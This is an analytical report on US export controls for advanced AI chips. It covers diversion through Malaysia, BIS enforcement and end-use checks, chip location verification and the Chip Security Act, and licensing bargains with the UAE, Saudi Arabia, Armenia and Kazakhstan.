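Malaysia is the only small host with enough public data for a rough estimate of the share of imported chips that was diverted. It imported $4.9 billion of GPUs in 2024 and another $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which relies on Taiwanese trade data. If all of the $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records were smuggled chips, it would equal 28% of those imports. But the gap covers all of 2025, while the import figures end in April. If imports had continued at the same pace until December, the share would be about 13%. Smuggled chips also sell for more than their original price, which would lower the share further.

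A calculation from worldwide figures gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to its import data, about 18% of the world's AI compute was in countries other than the United States and China. If all the smuggled chips were first recorded as imports to those countries, about a sixth of the countries' apparent supply went to China. Epoch AI's full range of estimates gives a share between 7% and 40%. These figures are probably a little high because some smuggled chips left directly from the United States.

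On this evidence, most of the chips Malaysia imported stayed there. Many of them still served Chinese customers. Half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity is 700 megawatts, enough for somewhat under 700,000 H100-equivalents if it all ran AI chips. Not all of it does, but Chinese companies could still have rented as much computing power in Malaysia as they obtained there by smuggling. None of the three estimates includes rented computing power.

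Averaging diversion across third countries would be unfair to most of them. Prosecutors have named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as transit points, but none of the cases described here involves Iceland or Portugal. The cases also don't match the new licence list very well. C4ADS found shipments through India, which BIS did not add to the list. BIS did add Brazil because of the risk of diversion, although Brazil appears in none of these cases. Officials may have intelligence that they can't publish, but this leaves Brazilian buyers unable to respond to it.

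## Enforcement before and after delivery

US officials can refuse a licence before a chip ships. Once the chip is in a foreign data centre, they need help from the operator, the supplier or the host government even to find out whether it's still there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does most of its inspections at that later stage.

### Checks before delivery

Sellers do most of the buyer screening. If a sale needs a licence, BIS can attach conditions to it. For example, the buyer may have to keep the chips in a named building, report regularly, admit US inspectors and agree not to resell the chips.

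The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also visit the buyer before it approves a sale, but it rarely does. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year counts 54 of these pre-licence checks worldwide, for goods of all kinds. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, or roughly 560 for every visit. The average application took 62 days, up from 60 the year before, so the 2025 backlog doesn't seem to have slowed the typical case much.

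BIS has few enforcement officials overseas. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that BIS had 25 and wanted 65. He also asked to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its budget from $122 million to $301 million, because its resources were "spread too thin". A year earlier, Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers overseas, though that figure and Kessler's 25 may not cover the same jobs. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

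### Inspections after delivery

BIS made another 1,786 visits in the 2025 fiscal year to check on goods that had already arrived. It calls both kinds of visit "end-use checks", and officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them. If there were a dozen such officers, each averaged about 135 checks that year, or more than two a week.

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check works. A BIS specialist picks a risky shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges a date, visits the site, tries to account for the goods and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of diversion or misuse. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the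 company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it.

US officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's consent to check a company. But under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if the government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can start to put the company on its Unverified List. Once it is listed, sellers can't use licence exceptions for the company, and they need a signed statement from it before making other sales. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. A data centre could therefore lose its suppliers because its government blocked a visit, even if every chip was in place.

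The auditors examined 676 checks from the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. Officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, so about one check in seven led to no conclusion. The audit didn't cover AI chips, but its criticisms of how BIS chooses shipments probably apply to them too. Specialists searched millions of records manually and with spreadsheets. One looked at shipments from 12 months earlier, while another went back as far as five years. AI servers present a further difficulty because companies file US export declarations only for goods that leave the United States, so there is no declaration for a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia.

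An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a site should have 20,000 chips and a tenth are missing. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 serial numbers to raise it to 95%. Random sampling works badly, though, if the operator has time to borrow chips from another site or set up replicas, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

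### Checking a chip's location remotely

A computer at a known place can test roughly where a chip is. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

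If a chip replies to a signal from a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer.

Real connections take detours and get congested, which loosens the limit. The method can distinguish Malaysia from southern China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru just across the strait. A smuggler who managed to extract a chip's secret key could also leave a device with the key in Malaysia and ship the chip elsewhere. Location checks don't show who is using a chip, so they can't detect a Chinese customer who rents computing power.

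Nvidia already has a tool of this kind. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips and presents it as an optional service for data-centre operators to monitor the health of their chips. A smuggler wouldn't install it, and honest customers may not either, so a chip's absence from the system doesn't prove it was smuggled.

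### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Secretary would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a location check like the one above or periodic inspections. On this wording, the requirement would apply to new shipments and to installed chips that change hands or uses, but not to other installed chips.

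Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so operators could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. This is a weakness, but the Commerce Department could fix it by requiring inspections at short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, but put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Its own software is better evidence that at least a rough location check is feasible.

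The bill wasn't yet law in early December 2026, but lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* had suggested in November that tighter controls might win a veto-proof majority.

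Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That could let US officials stop chips already in a foreign data centre, which they can't do now.

For now, officials depend heavily on company reports. Sellers have to file them for licence-free sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries added in November, and licence conditions can require operators to file them too. Inspectors can use the reports to check whether chips are where they should be.

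### What Malaysia and Singapore can enforce

A host government can search a warehouse, question a company's directors and seize goods. To use those powers well, it needs a suitable law and some idea of where to look.

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or ship them through the country. It relied on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires companies to give 30 days' notice before exporting goods that aren't on Malaysia's control list if they know or suspect the goods will be misused. The ministry said it was also considering whether to add the chips to the list.

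Malaysia requires a permit when chips leave the country but no licence to import them. Officials may therefore first learn about a server when its owner applies to send it abroad, which a smuggler won't do.

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He said Malaysia couldn't enforce US rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). With the names, Malaysia could track shipments in a public registry.

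The United States may not have a complete list to give. Most sales to Malaysia needed no US licence before 19 November, so Nvidia, the server makers and their dealers probably have the best records. US law also makes licensing information confidential unless officials decide that releasing it is in the national interest. BIS will now get many of the names Johari wants from licence applications and sellers' reports, at least for new shipments.

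Malaysia could also compile its own list of AI chip imports, without American help, by requiring a separate customs code or an import permit. Importers already file customs declarations, but ordinary customs codes may not distinguish an AI server from other computers. Either measure would add paperwork for legitimate data centres, which Malaysia has been trying to attract.

Since the November rule, Malaysia has begun reviewing under its own law whether companies re-exported chips, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). It has also told operators across 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or deal with the seven companies that BIS listed in the Megaspeed case. Operators can easily check for seven names, but recognising a new front company is much harder. Malaysia also asked Washington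 to explain how the rule applies to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

Singapore has better records because companies generally need a customs permit to import or export goods. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act also requires a permit to export or tranship sensitive items on a list based on international agreements. Singapore's government says it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it expects companies not to evade them through deception. Singapore's prosecutors can therefore act on a false declaration more easily than on a breach of US licensing rules.

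Singapore's customs officers can inspect only goods that pass through the country, so they can't inspect servers that a Singaporean trader buys in Taiwan and ships directly to Malaysia. In February 2025, a minister told parliament that products delivered to Singapore made up only about 1% of Nvidia's revenue, although companies there paid for a much larger share.

### Leverage over chips already installed

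A host government might promise to keep out certain customers and then change its mind once the data centre is running, but the legal controls would still apply. For example, an operator that turned a large part of the site over to Chinese customers would need a licence for the change of use.

If the operator went ahead without a license, BIS could fine it. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the maximum as about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, which would be $1 billion for servers worth $500 million. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, considers the penalties too low to deter offenders. A state-owned operator with no American assets might not pay.

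The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General says BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. BIS can act faster by refusing licences or restricting an operator's suppliers.

A data centre that can't buy new chips shrinks as its old ones fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 59% of them to GPU problems. At that rate, there would be about one GPU fault a year for every ten chips. Many faults don't destroy a chip, so permanent losses would probably be lower. An operator could also use parts from broken machines to repair others. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, so most of the chips could last longer than the political dispute.

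Because the EAR ban servicing illegally transferred chips, the operator could lose warranty repairs, help from Nvidia's engineers and specialised parts for networking and cooling. A missing network part can leave many working chips idle. Software is harder to cut off, because installed programs keep running and Nvidia publishes many of its drivers for download. But without new versions, the operator would eventually miss security fixes and struggle to run newer AI software.

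Adding an operator to the Entity List restricts its supplies and may also lead banks and foreign customers to avoid it, even where the law doesn't require them to. A listing would do the most harm to a company with other data centres to supply.

US officials have the most control when an American company owns the chips. They can order the company to stop serving a customer, and its staff can lock accounts, erase data and shut down machines remotely. The host government could seize the building and stop the company from removing the hardware, but it would then have to get the machines working without the owner's help.

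**Penalties against the host state.** The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. It says it could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The rule's summary doesn't define "tolerate", so a government that lacks the staff to detect smuggling can't be sure it will avoid these penalties.

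The threat of new licence requirements matters more to Iceland than to Malaysia, which already faces them. Import restrictions would worry Malaysia more, because its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, or about $58 billion. BIS also runs the investigations behind American semiconductor tariffs. But Malaysian factories package and test chips for American companies, so broad import restrictions would also hurt the United States.

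### How long a cut-off cluster would stay near the frontier

A data centre cut off from new chips would fall behind mainly because its competitors kept growing. Suppose a host has one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, loses 10% of its working chips each year and gets no replacements. The largest site now has about 1.475 million. In Epoch AI's data, the size of the largest site doubles every seven months, while Epoch's projection of 3.7 million for January 2028 implies a doubling time of about ten months.

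| Time after the cut-off | H100-equivalents still working | Share of the largest site, if the record doubles every 7 months | Share if it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 68% | 68% |
| 1 year | 900,000 | 19% | 27% |
| 2 years | 810,000 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 years | 730,000 | 1% | 4% |

If "near the frontier" means at least a quarter of the largest site's capacity, the cluster would stay there for about 9 to 13 months. Even if no chips failed, it would stay there only a month or two longer. Nvidia now releases a new generation or a major upgrade about once a year, so after two years the cluster would also use more electricity than newer clusters for the same work.

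The estimate depends on continued growth at the frontier. If a shortage of electricity or money slowed construction, the cut-off cluster would stay competitive for longer, and the threat of refusing new chips would be somewhat weaker.

### What a cut-off can't undo

Installed chips keep working when supply stops. Nvidia told CNBC that its monitoring software doesn't allow the company or outsiders to disable them. Vietnam Star quotes the company as saying, "There is no kill switch." At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of a million H100-equivalents could do the 10^26 operations of a leading 2025 training run in about a day and a half, and ten times as many in about two weeks. Even after the cluster was too small to compete in training, it could run models for the host's government, armed forces or businesses for years.

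A finished model is also easy to copy. A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and a connection that carries one gigabyte per second could transfer it in about 17 minutes. Shutting down the data centre afterwards wouldn't affect the copy. The diffusion rule's control on model weights no longer applies, so a local developer wouldn't need a licence under that rule to send weights abroad.

Seizing an American developer's model would be harder. The developer can encrypt the weights and keep the keys elsewhere, so a government that took over the building might get the chips without a usable model. If a local company trained the model, the government wouldn't face that obstacle.

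The threat of a cut-off is therefore strongest against a government that wants to keep buying chips every year. It would be much weaker against one that needed the cluster for a single training run, or that already expected a serious conflict with the United States. To guard against such governments, US officials would have to limit the number of chips they approve or require that an American company own them.

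## Agreements that gave host states access

US officials have approved chips for states that need licences in return for political and commercial commitments. A country that wants new chips every year has a reason to keep those commitments, and US officials have used this in negotiations. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rich and already did business with Chinese technology companies. Armenia and Kazakhstan have much less money, but since November 2025 they have obtained licences for about as many chips.

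### The bargain

All four hosts offered land and electricity. The Gulf states also offered capital for their own data centres and for projects in the United States. Each government offered some diplomatic alignment with Washington, and each could buy Chinese equipment if talks failed. In return for access to the chips, US officials have asked for investment in the United States, security controls on the chips, the removal of Chinese equipment and partners, and a large role for American companies as owners or operators.

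A simple model from the mathematician John Nash helps explain who gets the better terms. Each side's strength depends on what it would get without a deal. If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, the host receives:

host's share = h + (V − h − w) ÷ 2

Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, and that without it the host would get 10 and the United States 40. The deal adds 50, which the two sides split equally, so the host gets 10 + 25 = 35 and the United States gets 65. If a Chinese supplier could offer the host something worth 30, the host's share would rise to 45. If instead the host's help in a regional conflict raised the value of the deal to 140, its share would rise to 55.

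Nobody can measure these values for a real country, but the model roughly predicts that a rich host with a good Chinese alternative should get better terms than a poor host without one, unless the poor host has something else Washington wants.

### The Emirates give up Chinese equipment

The Emirates needed US permission for advanced chips earlier than most countries. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that US officials had begun requiring licences to export its A100 and H100 chips to some customers in the Middle East. That November the requirement took effect for all of Country Group D:4, which then included the Emirates.

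American officials were particularly worried about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, because it had worked with Huawei and invested in Chinese technology firms. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. A few months later G42 said it had sold its investments in China.

In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an agreement on security and responsible use, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

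The first chips to arrive after this were for Microsoft's own data centres. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates. That equals about 6,800 H100s, or less than 1% of a frontier chip volume. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, as newer GB300s.

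G42 therefore weakened its fallback before it had received many chips. This reduced its bargaining power in the short run, because returning to Huawei would have been expensive. But American officials were unlikely to approve large sales to a company with Huawei equipment in its network, so G42 probably had to give up the equipment to get a large deal.

### The framework of May 2025

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two days after his administration dropped the diffusion rule. The two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a 5-gigawatt campus. The campus will be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American partners.

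The White House said the Emirates had promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. This makes the deal expensive for the host, which has to support at least one gigawatt in the United States for every gigawatt at home. The Emirates also agreed to bring their national security rules closer to those of the United States and to prevent diversion.

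Reuters reported that a draft would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. If those chips were B300s, the full yearly total would exceed a frontier chip volume of 400,000, and G42's share would be a quarter of that volume. The draft set out what the governments were willing to discuss, and sellers still needed a licence for each sale.

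Licences came slowly. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had issued the first ones under the framework, for American companies' projects, but none for G42. On 19 November the department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to both G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. This most naturally means 35,000 each, though it could mean a joint total. For G42, 35,000 chips would be about 9% of a frontier volume, and a third more than the diffusion rule would have allowed under ordinary licences for a whole country, even one with a government agreement.

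### From licences to an exemption

In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates got better terms than any other state in the region except Israel. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows G42 and the other approved buyers to receive any number of AI chips without a licence.

BIS gave military and commercial reasons. The United States had made the Emirates a "Major Defense Partner" in 2024, and the Emirates had, in BIS's words, "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also cited over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the Emirates' own trade controls, and the presence of a US export control officer there. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* relays a report that the chips were a reward for help in the war.

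BIS expects the whole rule, which also covers military equipment and other goods, to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. But a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so even a small reduction can greatly affect supply.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 covers AI chips but not the military and other sensitive goods that the American companies on the list can now receive, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The two companies will also have to apply to stay on the list if they haven't become "US companies" by the April 2027 deadline. By September, G42 was in early talks about bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States but had not made a final decision, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026).

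If the talks fail, the Emirates could still host chips at the Abu Dhabi campus. The eight American companies' approval has no expiry date, so they could own the chips while G42, the country's own AI company, provided the buildings and power. G42 would control fewer chips under this arrangement. Buying through a ministry probably wouldn't help, because the approval for government agencies excludes state-owned companies and contractors.

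### Progress at the Abu Dhabi site

Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE would have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026. That would take about 100,000 GB300s, nearly three times the number the Commerce Department authorised for G42 in November 2025. The rest would have to be exported under other companies' licences or the July exemption, so the projection depends on large deliveries in the second half of 2026.

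In late October, a year and a half after the framework, the site's first 200 megawatts were still "expected" to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The site is also far from a frontier volume, since 200 megawatts is a fifth of the planned cluster and 4% of the planned campus.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has offered much the same as the Emirates. When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House in November 2025, he raised his country's investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. The US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership. Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, the state-backed Saudi AI company, and Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

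The Commerce Department's authorisation the same day covered at most 35,000 chips for Humain, or 6% of that plan. Eleven months later, Hancock reports, Humain and Nvidia announced a programme to deploy around 27,000 GPUs with up to 84 megawatts of capacity. It was due to start in the fourth quarter of 2026, with large deployments from the middle of 2027. If these are GB300s, the whole programme would fit within the 2025 authorisation. Licences are therefore not Humain's only constraint. A data centre also needs buildings, power connections and customers, which take time.

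Saudi Arabia has no exemption like the Emirati one, so Elon Musk's AI company needs a licence to import chips into Saudi Arabia but not into the Emirates.

### Armenia

Armenia, with about three million people and an economy roughly one-twentieth the size of the Emirates', couldn't offer investments comparable to the Gulf states'. Its main project belongs to Firebird, an American start-up founded by Armenian-born and Armenian-American entrepreneurs.

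The political setting was unusually favourable. In August 2025 Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, met President Trump and the president of Azerbaijan in Washington. Armenia and Azerbaijan moved towards a peace treaty, and Armenia agreed to let the United States develop a transport route through its territory. On the same visit, Armenia signed a memorandum with the United States on AI and technology. According to Firebird's announcement (2026), the data centre opened exactly a year later, and Pashinyan noted the anniversary at the opening.

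Firebird obtained its first US export licence in November 2025. In February 2026, it and the US government announced a second phase during Vice President JD Vance's visit to Yerevan. The expansion, which included a licence for 41,000 GB300s, brought the project to $4 billion and about 50,000 GPUs, according to *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026). Under the diffusion rule's ordinary allocation, all of Armenia could have received only about 13,200 such chips over three years.

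The site that opened on 8 August 2026 is far smaller, with a specification of 6,144 B200s and 15 megawatts of power. Those chips are equivalent to about 14,000 H100s, or 1.4% of a frontier volume. Firebird plans to have more than 70,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts in Armenia by the end of 2027.

The plans for the later sites are hard to reconcile with that total. Constantin says the second site will have 75,000 of Nvidia's next-generation VR200 chips and 125 megawatts of power, and that the third will be of similar size. Together they would have about 150,000 chips, twice the stated target. The second site would also have only 1.7 kilowatts per chip, compared with 2.4 at the site that has opened, even though the new chips need more power. The 75,000 figure may count dies, since each VR200 package contains two and Nvidia has sometimes counted them separately. If so, each site would have 37,500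 packages, which fits both the power supply and the target.

Firebird would also need further US approval for at least some of these chips, since the licence Constantin describes covers GB300s.

ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Firebird has reserved 20% of its capacity for Armenian users and will rent the rest to foreign companies. The Armenian share is about 1,200 chips today and would be 14,000 if Firebird reached its target. Perplexity, an American AI search company, is one of the first foreign customers.

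Eleveight AI, like Firebird, has advanced chips in Armenia. Eleveight AI (2026) announced in May that it had opened a data centre with B300 chips in the town of Gagarin, with an investment of up to $120 million in its first phase. Those chips would also have needed US approval.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has more to offer than Armenia. It has coal, oil, uranium and plenty of empty land, and it borders both Russia and China. In November 2025 it agreed to join the Abraham Accords, the US-backed agreements between Israel and several mostly Muslim countries. An American company also won the right to develop large tungsten deposits there. During the same period Kazakhstan announced a plan to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips.

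The main agreement followed in June 2026, when the government, Firebird and Nvidia announced a $10 billion package for Data Center Valley, a site near the coal mines of Ekibastuz. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley*, the host offers land, investment incentives, cheap electricity, 300 megawatts of power already available and room to expand to one gigawatt. The plan is for 100,000 chips, including GB300s and the newer Vera Rubin.

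The package consists of a cooperation agreement between Firebird and the AI ministry and a term sheet with Kazakhtelecom, the national telecoms company. *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* (Stan, 2026) describes the deal as worth "up to" $10 billion, which is more accurate than the headline figure. Firebird's Kazakh subsidiary is to obtain and finance the computing equipment, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*, while Kazakhtelecom is the project's operator.

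The government expects the project to earn at least $3 billion a year from customers abroad, which is ambitious but possible. At $4 an hour each, 100,000 chips rented all year would bring in $3.5 billion, so customers would have to rent about 86% of the available hours to reach $3 billion. They would also have to accept slower connections than in Western Europe. Kazakhstan is trying to speed these up with a fibre-optic cable under the Caspian Sea to Azerbaijan.

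By August 2026 Firebird had a BIS authorisation for 125 megawatts of capacity at the site. AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026) puts the number of licensed chips at 45,000. AiSeek is a news aggregator and the figure is unofficial, but it is plausible because it implies 2.8 kilowatts per chip, close to the figure for Firebird's first Armenian site. In November the first phase was still under construction.

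Plans for the second phase show how hard it is to keep Chinese companies out. Firebird, the gaming company Boosteroid and the investment firm Gaw Capital have signed preliminary agreements for another 480 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Firebird AI построит в Казахстане ИИ ЦОД мощностью 480 МВт* (2026). Gaw Capital is headquartered in Hong Kong, which the EAR treat as part of China. It could probably finance a building, but if it became the chip buyer's ultimate parent, BIS would review license applications under a presumption of denial.

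### Chips announced, licensed and installed

News reports often treat announced, licensed and installed chips as the same thing. The table separates them for the four hosts.

| Host | Announced | Licensed | Installed or under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 a year in a draft framework | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025, plus licences for American companies; no numerical limit for approved buyers since July 2026 | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s at Microsoft by late 2025; first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE expected in 2026 |
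| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 for Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Programme for 27,000 GPUs due to start in late 2026 |
| Armenia | More than 70,000 by the end of 2027 | 41,000 GB300s, plus the first phase | 6,144 B200s at Firebird's first site, plus a smaller project with B300s |
| Kazakhstan | 100,000 | Reportedly 45,000 | First phase of Data Center Valley under construction; separate state supercomputer with H200s |

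The licensed figure is a small fraction of the announced one for Saudi Arabia and roughly half for Armenia and Kazakhstan. On these figures, none of the four countries has installed close to a frontier volume, and only the United Arab Emirates has permission to reach one without further approval from BIS.

### Does bargaining power explain the results?

The number of chips does not match the model's prediction about rich and poor hosts. Armenia had little money and no serious prospect of a large Chinese cluster, since Huawei could barely supply its customers in China. Yet Armenia's licence for 41,000 chips was larger than G42's first one. Saudi Arabia had far more capital and closer business ties with Huawei but received no more chips than G42.

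The model fits these agreements better if V, the total value of the deal, includes political benefits. An American data centre in Armenia gave Washington a visible presence in a country where Russia had long been the dominant power. It also supported a peace process that President Trump had claimed credit for. The United States gave up little, because 41,000 chips are a tiny part of Nvidia's output and an American company would own them. Kazakhstan similarly offered minerals and diplomatic support in a region between Russia and China.

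Bargaining power explains the terms better than the number of chips. Armenia and Kazakhstan accepted an American company as the buyer of the chips, and foreign customers will use most of the Armenian capacity. G42 was able to buy its own chips, though it may have to accept an American majority owner to keep doing so. The Gulf states seem to have used their money to secure a larger role for their own companies.

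The Emirates and Saudi Arabia both promised enormous investments, but only the Emirates got an exemption, which suggests that capital alone isn't enough. BIS emphasised the war with Iran as the reason for the exemption, and G42's earlier break with China probably helped. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as the Emirates had also done business with President Trump's family.

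Other small states can also learn only a limited amount from past bargains. Armenia's position in 2025 came from a peace agreement that few countries could imitate. Portugal and Uruguay, for example, have no comparable conflict to help settle, though neither currently needs a destination licence.

### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

The United States has also created two standing channels for cooperation, which could in principle spare small states from negotiating their own deals.

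**Pax Silica** is a US-led group of countries that have promised to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration, in December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India in February.

Membership in Pax Silica has had no automatic effect on licensing. Qatari buyers still need licences. Singapore was among the first to sign, but BIS added it to the licence list eleven months later. The Emirates gained an exemption after joining, but Pax Silica is not among the reasons given in the July rule. Armenia obtained its first licence before the group existed.

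A member may still benefit indirectly, because its officials can argue for better treatment at regular meetings. Singapore's case suggests that this helps less than a clean record on chip diversion.

The **American AI Exports Program**, which President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create in July 2025, helps companies instead of countries. Groups of American companies can propose complete packages of chips, networking, cloud services, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government can then provide loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomatic help for the packages it selects.

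This could help a poor host finance a project, which a licence doesn't do. A $4 billion project is worth about 15% of Armenia's annual economic output, and a private lender may not want to take the risk. But the order requires every package to comply with US export controls, so a group selling to Kazakhstan would still need a licence from BIS. The Commerce Department runs both the programme and BIS, so a selected package might get faster attention. Firebird did not credit the programme or Pax Silica when it announced its Kazakh authorisation.

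### Security risks in the Gulf

Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that critics of the Emirati exemption fear companies there could rent the computing power to China. G42's history gives this fear some basis, because the company changed its alliances once for commercial reasons and could do so again if American supply became less attractive.

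The July rule partly addresses this objection. BIS stated that approval doesn't override its controls on end users and end uses, which since November have included the limit on serving Chinese customers. BIS also has an officer in the country, though one officer can't monitor how customers use a cluster of 100,000 chips.

The controls don't protect data centres from physical attack. In March 2026 Amazon said that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. The alliance that helped the Emirates obtain chips also makes their data centres more likely targets for Iran. An attack on one site could destroy much of what the host had paid for, although supporters of the Gulf projects can point out that losing it wouldn't cripple an American developer, because most American computing power remains at home.

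Armenia and Kazakhstan present a different risk because both belong to a customs union with Russia, and goods can cross the borders between members with few checks. Western governments have complained since 2022 that traders use both countries to send restricted electronics to Russia. American ownership should make large-scale diversion of Firebird's chips harder, and a missing rack would be easy to notice at a site with only 6,144 chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need more careful inspection.

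### Favouritism

Democrats in Congress suspect that business ties influenced the Emirati deals. The state-backed firm MGX made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a Trump family crypto business. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026 that an investment company tied to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42, had also agreed to buy 49% of that business for $500 million. The agreement dated from January 2025, four months before the AI framework.

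The crypto company denied that the investment had anything to do with chip policy. BIS's stated reasons are also substantial, because few countries gave the United States comparable help against Iran. The public evidence doesn't show that the payments changed a decision, but it can't rule that out because there is no published standard for the exemption.

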